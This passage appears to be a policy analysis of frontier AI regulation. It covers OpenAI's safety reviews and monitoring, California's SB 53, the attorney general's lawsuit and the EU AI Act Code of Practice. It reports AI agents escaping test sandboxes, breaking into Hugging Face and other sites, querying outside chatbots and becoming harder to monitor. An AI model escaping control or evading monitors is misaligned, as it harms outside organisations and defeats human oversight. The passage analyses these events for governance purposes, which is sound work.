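Some experts thought OpenAI should have acted sooner. They told Nolan in July that the models in the Hugging Face incident already seemed to meet the Critical definition. OpenAI did not answer her questions about this, and in August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Johnston, who thought the models had crossed the threshold on a plain reading, conceded that the wording left room for dispute. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the incident had involved the most severe kind.

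A smaller escape followed on September 20, when a research model in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. In August it had allowed 30 minutes for likely breaches of a critical boundary, a limit that applies here only if OpenAI classed this as one. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of protection.

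### Reviews before a model moves on

In its guidelines on safety cases, published on September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training would stop by default unless the developer had a documented argument for continuing. This was a much heavier burden on developers than the one OpenAI had accepted in February.

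The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI presented them as early best practices and was working on a framework to codify them. It warned that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company manages a model from training to release. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a review of its behavior and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold release.

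The step from research to internal use matters most for the February dispute. OpenAI now describes it as a major change in risk, because a model that leaves the sandbox can reach the internet, employees' messages and the company's source code. Before that step, staff must test whether the model behaves as intended and how easily others can monitor it. For example, a model that plans to cheat is easier to monitor if it writes out the plan in its reasoning.

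Once employees start using the model, OpenAI monitors everything it does. This monitoring covers all frontier models in internal use, whether or not anyone has shown that they have long-range autonomy. Employees who use Codex, the company's programming assistant, must generally also turn on a tool that checks potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user. This tool can stop an action before it does damage, which the asynchronous monitoring in February could not. OpenAI has therefore adopted much of what its critics said the framework already required.

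Insiders still judge the reviews. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them. Outside organizations test the most capable models before release, but the review before internal use does not appear to need outside approval, even though outsiders have the least chance of noticing a missing safeguard at that stage.

OpenAI has also promised to investigate every safeguard failure, even a harmless one, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident in which a group of its agents took over a page on a German wiki.

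### What drove the changes

Some of these changes were fairly clearly responses to the incidents. OpenAI restricted its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, and it paused training in September on the day of the second escape. In November, it linked its stricter requirements for training, testing and release to the events of July.

The August measures are harder to attribute. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" but agreed that the incident had made them more urgent. In its written statement the same day, OpenAI gave both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency. Both explanations are plausible, and they may be impossible to separate because the test results came only a month after the break-in.

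The restrictions on Astra are the best evidence that a written rule made a difference. OpenAI had committed years earlier to rating its models for cybersecurity, and its framework specified what should follow a Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed development because the framework required it. OpenAI, like Anthropic with its ASL-3 safeguards, acted on a danger it could not rule out. It might have been less willing to do so if its models had not just broken into another company.

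There is little sign that writing the February rationale led OpenAI to improve its safeguards. It promised then to speed up its work on monitoring and autonomy tests, but it had started the monitoring months before it published the card. By July, the monitoring still did not cover every run in which models used tools. The framework revision OpenAI announced in August was also much broader than the clarification it had promised. It was meant to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment.

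However, the rationale was useful to outsiders. OpenAI had made a specific claim about what its model could not do, and had admitted that its monitoring was inadequate without that claim. When newer models appeared to act alone for days, the published rationale made it easier for critics to ask why the safeguards were still missing. A company that looks only at its own interests might conclude that it should be vaguer next time.

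Outside pressure had no visible effect in February, when OpenAI answered the Midas Project without changing its position. The pressure was much stronger by August. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, describes security incidents at several AI companies and growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. But the Hugging Face incident was one of the reasons for that pressure, so the incident and the pressure are hard to separate as causes.

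The order of events suggests that the break-in mattered more than the explanation. In February, OpenAI disclosed the weakness in its monitoring, and an outside group objected within days. But OpenAI extended monitoring to every tool-using training and test run of its strongest models only after the break-in.

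## California's frontier AI law

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote the policy that it later amended or reinterpreted. Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has made such policies legally binding on the large developers that write them. Each developer chooses its own safeguards and does not have to explain why it left others out, but it must keep the safeguards it promised or openly revise its policy.

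### What developers must do

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The main duties fall on large developers, defined as those with revenue, including affiliates', of more than $500 million in the previous year.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

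*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), the law's central provision, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, outside assessment, and the risks of using models internally. The law does not prescribe the approaches themselves.

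The same section contains four other duties:

- When it releases a new model, the developer must publish a transparency report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report.
- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
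- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.
- If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for violations, and the penalty depends on their severity, up to $1 million each.

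A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. It does not have to justify omitting a safeguard it never promised.

SB 53 formally shifts the burden of proof to the developer only when a safety employee sues over retaliation. If the employee was dismissed, for example, and shows that reporting a danger probably contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Clear and convincing evidence is the middle standard from *Addington*. The law does not require developers to prove that they had good reasons for omitting a safety measure such as a monitor.

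### The duty of care in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stricter duty in SB 1047. The final version of that bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Under a duty of reasonable care, a developer cannot defend a missing monitor by saying that it never promised one. A court would ask what a careful developer would have done, so the developer would need a good reason for every important omission. In an ordinary American lawsuit, however, the state would have to prove that the developer had been careless. SB 1047 would therefore have put less of the burden on developers than British safety law puts on employers, who bear the burden of proof.

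Newsom objected that the first bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts. SB 53 also focuses on the largest models, so it hardly answers that objection. The two bills differ more in what they require of developers, and KQED reports that Newsom signed SB 53 only after legislators had softened it to overcome industry resistance.

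The opening findings of SB 53 contain language similar to the old duty. There, the legislature observes that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The sections that follow don't require such care, but SB 53 leaves developers' duties under other laws in place. Those duties became important when California sued OpenAI.

### Dropping a safeguard

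Suppose the company from the opening example has run its monitor for a year and wants to switch it off to save $10 million. Assume the monitor guards against attacks the model would carry out largely on its own, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes cyberattacks that a person closely directs. The company's obligations under the law then depend on how it worded its framework.

| | The framework promises the monitor | The framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards |
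|---|---|---|
| Can the company drop the monitor? | Yes, if it amends the framework | Yes |
| What must it publish about the change? | The amended framework and a justification, within 30 days | Nothing |
| Who can reject its reasons? | Nobody | It owes no reasons |
| What if it drops the monitor silently? | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No penalty, unless it misleads the public |

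Even in the first case, the burden is light. The law does not define a "material" change or specify what a justification must contain. A company would break the law by lying in its justification, but not by giving a weak reason. A company could also amend the framework on March 1, release a model without the monitor the same day, and publish its reasons on March 31.

SB 53 is stricter than the British governance code in one respect. The code lets a company depart from a provision if it explains why, but SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework as written. If the developer needed to switch off the monitor for a week of repairs, it would have to amend the framework, unless the framework already included an exception for repairs. The law can therefore encourage developers to weaken a commitment permanently because of a temporary problem.

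The penalty is also small for a company of this size. If a court counted the missing monitor as a single violation, the company would pay at most $1 million after saving $10 million, so the fine alone would not make the monitor worth keeping. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a court might find more than one. A public finding that the company had broken its safety promises could also cost it far more than the fine in lost customers.

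### An incentive to be vague

A company's lawyers have a reason to prefer the second column. An outsider can easily show that a company broke a promise to monitor every conversation, but would find it much harder to show that its safeguards were not "appropriate".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates as its framework under SB 53, contains a good deal of loose language. OpenAI commits to "appropriate" mitigations tailored to each model, and it "may" seek advice from outside experts. It makes firmer promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to document why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. This documentation is close to a small safety case, but OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable and does not promise to publish its reasoning.

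OpenAI's more specific commitments, such as the safeguards that follow a High or Critical rating, are in its Preparedness Framework, which is separate from the framework SB 53 requires it to follow. If OpenAI broke one of these commitments now, it could argue that it had not violated its SB 53 framework. The argument might fail, because OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

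SB 53 limits how vague a framework can be. The framework must cover thresholds and safeguards, so an empty document would not comply. Developers can also amend their frameworks easily, so they lose little flexibility by making specific promises. If California made amendments harder, for example by requiring the state's approval, promises would become more reliable but developers would make fewer of them. Setting a minimum level of detail would address vague frameworks more directly.

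### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, accused OpenAI of at least three more violations of SB 53 (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Frontier Governance Framework sets three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

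OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with the law and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead. The reporters found it unclear why the company had published a system of tiers but no ratings.

The omission matters little for cyber offense. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework, whose definition of that level closely matches Tier 3, so a reader could work out the tier. The omission is more serious for loss of control because, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no such category. The framework covers AI that speeds up AI research, but that is only part of the loss-of-control risk.

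Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on the wording of its framework. OpenAI promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", which may excuse the missing ratings. But it also writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and SB 53 requires a published summary of such assessments when a model comes out. OpenAI should therefore have summarized any estimates it made, and if it made none, it was not following its own framework. Its best answer would be that the system cards cover the same risks under other headings.

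This dispute shows the law's value and its weakness. The Midas Project could make a precise accusation only because OpenAI had written down a precise system of tiers. A company that had promised only to "consider" loss of control would have been harder to accuse. The potential penalty is also modest, at most $3 million if a court found one violation per model.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

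On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while training and experimenting with those models.

OpenAI had a real reason to reduce the safeguards in the test that led to the break-in, since testers cannot measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to. The disagreement is mainly about whether OpenAI took enough other precautions and told the truth about them. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public its tests were under strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its AI agents had escaped. He also alleges that it failed to follow its internal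 policies, including the continuous monitoring described in the Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30 and claims that the company responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations, and the state will have to prove them.

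The complaint's cover page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and neither it nor the introductory paragraphs name SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that violate other statutes. But Headwaters Wire reports a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation, which is the amount available under unfair competition law, not SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

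The older laws have advantages for the state. Unfair competition law covers deceptive statements about safety in any document, including the Preparedness Framework. Public nuisance law does not depend on promises. The state must show that OpenAI's conduct substantially and unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, and a court can weigh the harm against the usefulness of the conduct when deciding whether the interference is unreasonable. OpenAI may therefore have to defend its reasons for testing models without safeguards, even though SB 53 never required it to publish those reasons. The state still bears the burden of persuasion, much as it would have under SB 1047.

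The suit also seeks remedies beyond those in SB 53, which provides only for fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, as reported by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The suit's fines may matter less. If a court found one violation by each of the two defendants for each of 80 incidents, the fines would total $400,000, though a count based on the number of people misled could be far higher. A court order could require a particular safeguard that OpenAI never promised, which SB 53 does not do.

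OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said that since the break-in OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The fact that other companies have the same problem is relevant to what OpenAI could reasonably have done, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

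### Proposals to strengthen the law

OpenAI had already said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before its models broke into Hugging Face (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change of position may be sincere, but stricter rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so they would disadvantage OpenAI less than acting alone would.

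The break-in exposed a gap in the law. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but most of the kinds of incident the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, partly because the law excludes the kind of evaluation it was running, but the law's text is less clear. One kind of reportable incident involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to bring out that behavior, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the break-in if its models had deceived it.

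Wiener defended SB 53 after the break-in, telling KQED that he still considered it strong and had worked hard to write a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. But he did not consider the work finished, because AI keeps changing so quickly.

Others disagree about how well the state can check what companies tell it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and makes enforcement depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

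ARI's description fits the text better, because SB 53 gives the state summaries and incident reports but does not require audits or give officials a right to inspect a developer's models. If Bonta's account of the subpoena is accurate, the state struggled to get information even after it began investigating. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents. It also lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces in implementing the law. That choice will largely determine whether vague promises remain the safer option for developers.

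Opponents worry that heavier duties would slow AI development. CSIS reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI for this reason. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could nullify any amendment. The Carnegie report takes a middle position, warning that governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. That is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but the law will produce little evidence about missing safeguards if developers never have to mention them.

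New York and Illinois have followed California's general approach. New York's legislature first passed a version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and a new state office will oversee them. The Illinois measure, S.B. 315, also centers on companies adopting and publishing safety frameworks.

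A modest amendment could shift more of the burden to developers in any of these states without reviving SB 1047. It could require developers to name, in each new model's transparency report, the common safeguards they left out and explain why. The company in the opening example would then have to explain its missing monitor even if it had never promised one. The state, or someone it trusted, would first have to decide which safeguards were common enough to list.

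## The EU Code of Practice for the most capable models

SB 53 does not require a developer to explain why it lacks a safeguard it never promised. The European Union comes closer to requiring such an explanation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can do so. Developers that follow the Code must give a regulator written reasons for several decisions, including the decision to release a model.

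### Following the Code or showing another way

Article 55 of the AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not list the safeguards these duties require.

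The Code supplies much of the missing detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to draft it and published it on July 10, 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign and follow the Code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a developer may rely on an approved code to show that it complies with Article 55. If it follows neither a code nor an official European standard, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. This applies "comply or explain" to the Code as a whole. It is stricter than the British governance rule because Article 55 still binds a developer that rejects the Code, and the Commission can penalize a developer whose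 alternative falls short. But the Act does not specify how convincing the developer's case must be.

Companies also have practical reasons to sign the Code. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

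Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must find other ways to meet the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, claiming that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. All of these companies would still have to satisfy Article 55 for any covered model they offered in the EU.

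### Where developers must give reasons

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, contains five main duties to give reasons. One concerns the developer's safety framework, and the other four concern the Model Report, which is like a system card but more detailed and written for the regulator. Both documents go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

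| Decision | Default | What the developer must write | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk to accept | The developer sets criteria, with measurable tiers for the main risks | Why using these criteria keeps the risk acceptable | AI Office, within five business days of the framework's final approval |
| Whether to proceed with a model | The developer stops unless it finds the risk acceptable | A detailed justification, the safety margin, and the conditions under which the reasoning would fail | AI Office, normally by release |
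| Whether to depart from a listed security measure | The developer adopts the measure | How its alternative achieves the same objective | AI Office, normally by release |
| Whether to do without outside evaluators | Outside evaluators test the model | How the developer meets one of two exceptions | AI Office, normally by release |
| Whether to claim lighter duties for a model no riskier than an earlier one | Full duties apply | How both models meet the criteria for the comparison | AI Office, normally by release |

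Developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must define tiers of capability for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. OpenAI published no ratings of its latest models under its loss-of-control tiers. The Code requires it to apply such tiers before release and report the results to the AI Office, and OpenAI may have done so privately.

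The criteria can still be weak. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the Code, with blanks where a developer would add its reasons. Its sample tier for cyberattacks describes a model that can solve hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and can do so half the time. METR warns that the safeguards it lists for a tier may not be sufficient and that it does not believe the template as a whole reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer could fill in every blank and still have a poor framework, unless the AI Office challenged its reasons.

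The rule on proceeding with a model resembles a safety-case gate, but the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and can then release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve its reasoning. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, as long as it first sends an interim version containing the justification.

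The chapter deals better with justifications that go out of date. The developer must say in advance what would undermine its justification, and update the Model Report if that happens. Serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for an update, even if they involved only a similar model. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to send an update at least every six months. Arguments like OpenAI's that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy need such checks.

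The security chapter comes closest to requiring companies to justify each omission. It lists specific measures, such as keeping the model's encryption keys on a dedicated security chip. A company that stored its keys elsewhere would have to prevent unauthorized access in another way and explain how. Arguing that the measure was too expensive would not be enough. HHS's advisers proposed a similar rule for patient data. The security duties do not apply if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

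### A missing monitor under the Code

The company in the opening example wants to release its model without a monitor. The chapter treats this kind of safeguard differently from security measures. Developers must adopt "appropriate" safety mitigations, and the chapter lists monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as one of eight examples. The company must describe the mitigations it uses, how they meet the requirement, and their limitations. It does not have to explain why it left out any of the listed examples.

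The AI Office could still object. In one of the chapter's recitals, introductory statements that guide its interpretation, the signatories recognize that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced approach can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The company could not meet that exception, because experts disagree too widely about the monitor's benefit. If such monitors were state of the art, the company would probably have to install one.

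But the company could answer that recitals do not create a separate duty, that "often" does not mean "always", and that its other safeguards already make the risk acceptable. The outcome would depend on how strictly the AI Office read "appropriate". The monitor might also never come up, because the company's report could be complete without mentioning it.

### Releasing a model without outside testers

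The rule on outside evaluators is much more specific. A developer must have qualified, independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the developer looked for evaluators early enough and found none who were adequately qualified.

Suppose the company has not hired anyone to test its model's hacking ability. The chapter gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search for evaluators, and says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. The company should therefore have allowed about eight weeks before release for both. If only a week is left, it cannot use its own deadline as an excuse. It also cannot reject all outside evaluators to protect its secrets, because those who need confidential information must agree not to disclose it.

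If the company did search in time, it would have to justify its use of the exception in its Model Report. A convincing justification would give the dates of the call, the number of applicants, and the expertise or security precautions that each lacked. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so the exception may sometimes be justified. But the company judges the applicants itself, so the AI Office would need to check whether the company had rejected qualified ones.

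Even if a company genuinely can't find evaluators, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. As an invented example, suppose it accepts at most a 5% chance that the model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and its own tests put the chance at 3%. If it thinks outside testers might have found twice the risk, it should use 6%, and it can't release the model without further safeguards or better evidence. This exception is sensible because omitting the precaution makes the remaining test harder to pass. However, the chapter lets the company decide how large the adjustment should be.

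A company that hires an evaluator must explain its choice, but it does not have to say why it rejected others. It could pick the least demanding of several qualified evaluators and still comply.

Under the other exception, the developer compares the new model with an earlier "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full risk assessment. The developer must know it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not create materially different dangers or score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. A developer could use this exception for a cheaper version of its best model, but probably not for a new model that was much better at hacking.

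A developer that qualifies also no longer has to give outside researchers free access to the model after release, update its Model Report every six months, or publish a summary. These exemptions save effort where a second assessment would find little, but they make the initial comparison more important. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the duties it skipped. That is a long time to keep selling a model whose main safety argument has failed, although the developer must still keep the model's risks acceptable in the meantime.

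### What the public sees

The AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions, except those that national security law requires. It can therefore notice a weakness that the public version hides, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring.

The public may see much less. Developers must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial and security information. The summary of a Model Report must describe in general terms the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but it does not have to give the reasons for releasing the model, departing from a security measure or not using outside evaluators.

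California takes nearly the opposite approach, because developers publish most of what SB 53 requires and officials receive little more. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to satisfy both sets of rules. Europe's approach makes it easier for a company to explain its decisions candidly, because it can admit a weakness without telling attackers or journalists. But outside experts cannot test the reasoning, and no one can easily find out whether writing a Model Report has ever led a company to delay a release or add a safeguard.

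Even the AI Office may not see some of a developer's reasons unless it asks for them. At least once a year, a developer must review whether it has followed its own framework and record any departures and the reasons for them. This record is the closest thing in the chapter to a British company's statement of non-compliance, but the developer is not required to send it to anyone. The developer must also be able to give the AI Office, on request, its key risk decisions and its reasons for relying on particular methods.

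### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Until August 2, 2026, the AI Office could only engage with developers informally. Since then, it has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also make a developer's commitments legally binding.

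The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, 30 times the cost of the monitor in the example. A European fine could therefore make omitting the monitor unprofitable, unlike a single penalty under SB 53, if the Commission discovered the omission and could show that it broke the law.

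On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). About 30 companies received requests, according to Radiocor's *Ue chiede informazioni a 30 aziende settore dopo ondata di incidenti*. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the questions covered protection against security threats, independent testing and monitoring after release. The Code requires developers to justify certain omissions in at least the first two areas.

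After their AI agents broke into outside organizations in the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

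In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But as far as is publicly known, by late November the Commission's enforcement against these developers had only requested information. Soares reports that the Commission had acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. An open letter quoted by Uuk urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

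Three or four months may be too short to judge a new regulator, but the AI Office also has few people for the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had wanted 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. They assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, few enough for the Office to read every report closely, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold.

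Legal uncertainty also limits enforcement. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Some lawyers doubt that the Commission's powers cover models still in testing, partly because of the Act's exemption for research. If they are right, the AI Office might be unable to act on a developer's reasons for omitting safeguards during testing, which is when several of the summer's break-ins occurred.

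### Who chooses the decisions to justify

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still largely decide which of their choices to justify. The Code requires developers to justify some decisions, such as the criteria for acceptable risk, but lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification. Many other judgments about values or commercial interests can pass as purely technical, so outsiders do not realize there was anything to dispute.

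She gives three examples. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes because the model might have been able to complete the task. This guards against underestimating the model's abilities but may overestimate them. OpenAI also released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Martino Lena considers all three decisions potentially defensible, but does not want safety to depend on companies' good faith.

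Her criticism fits some of these examples better than others. In a Model Report, a developer must describe how it scored its tests but need not defend the scoring, so OpenAI could report its treatment of refusals as a technical detail. Likewise, Anthropic would have to explain its choice of outside evaluators but not its decision to leave one out. The Code does cover the monitoring of Astra's reasoning, and the chapter specifically mentions reasoning that humans find harder to read. OpenAI must tell the AI Office about the limitations of its safeguards and justify the remaining risk, though the public may not see its explanation.

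Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where such judgments are unavoidable. Developers would have to match their decisions to points on this list and explain the principles behind them. The office would not prescribe the decisions, but it could compare companies and ask outliers why they differed. Developers could no longer leave a difficult decision out of their reports by choosing different headings.

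This would stop companies from deciding what readers will look for, which is a weakness of the frameworks they write themselves. It might also reduce the industry's influence over its own regulation. Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, warns that the AI Act and the Code together give large technology companies a growing role as "co-stewards of regulation" and create a risk of regulatory capture. A list that companies could not edit would leave them less room to define the questions, though they would still lobby over its contents.

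The case against more prescriptive rules is strongest when they dictate particular safeguards. Such rules can go out of date quickly and may stop developers from finding better methods. The Code recommends a review only about every two years, apart from rare emergencies. One of the chapter's recitals encourages regulators to recognize alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Martino Lena agrees that fixed safety standards would be too ambitious for now.

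A list of decisions avoids most of this problem but creates others. She says dozens of judgments shape a model's safety. If developers had to defend all of them, their reasons might become as empty as those doctors gave for overriding alerts, and a unit of 36 people could not properly investigate hundreds of explanations.

The AI Office can add detail without rewriting the Code. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report interpreting the Code's rules on who is responsible for managing risk within a company. It includes a detailed checklist based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries. In a similar document, the AI Office could identify the ten or so safety decisions that matter most and ask developers to justify them.

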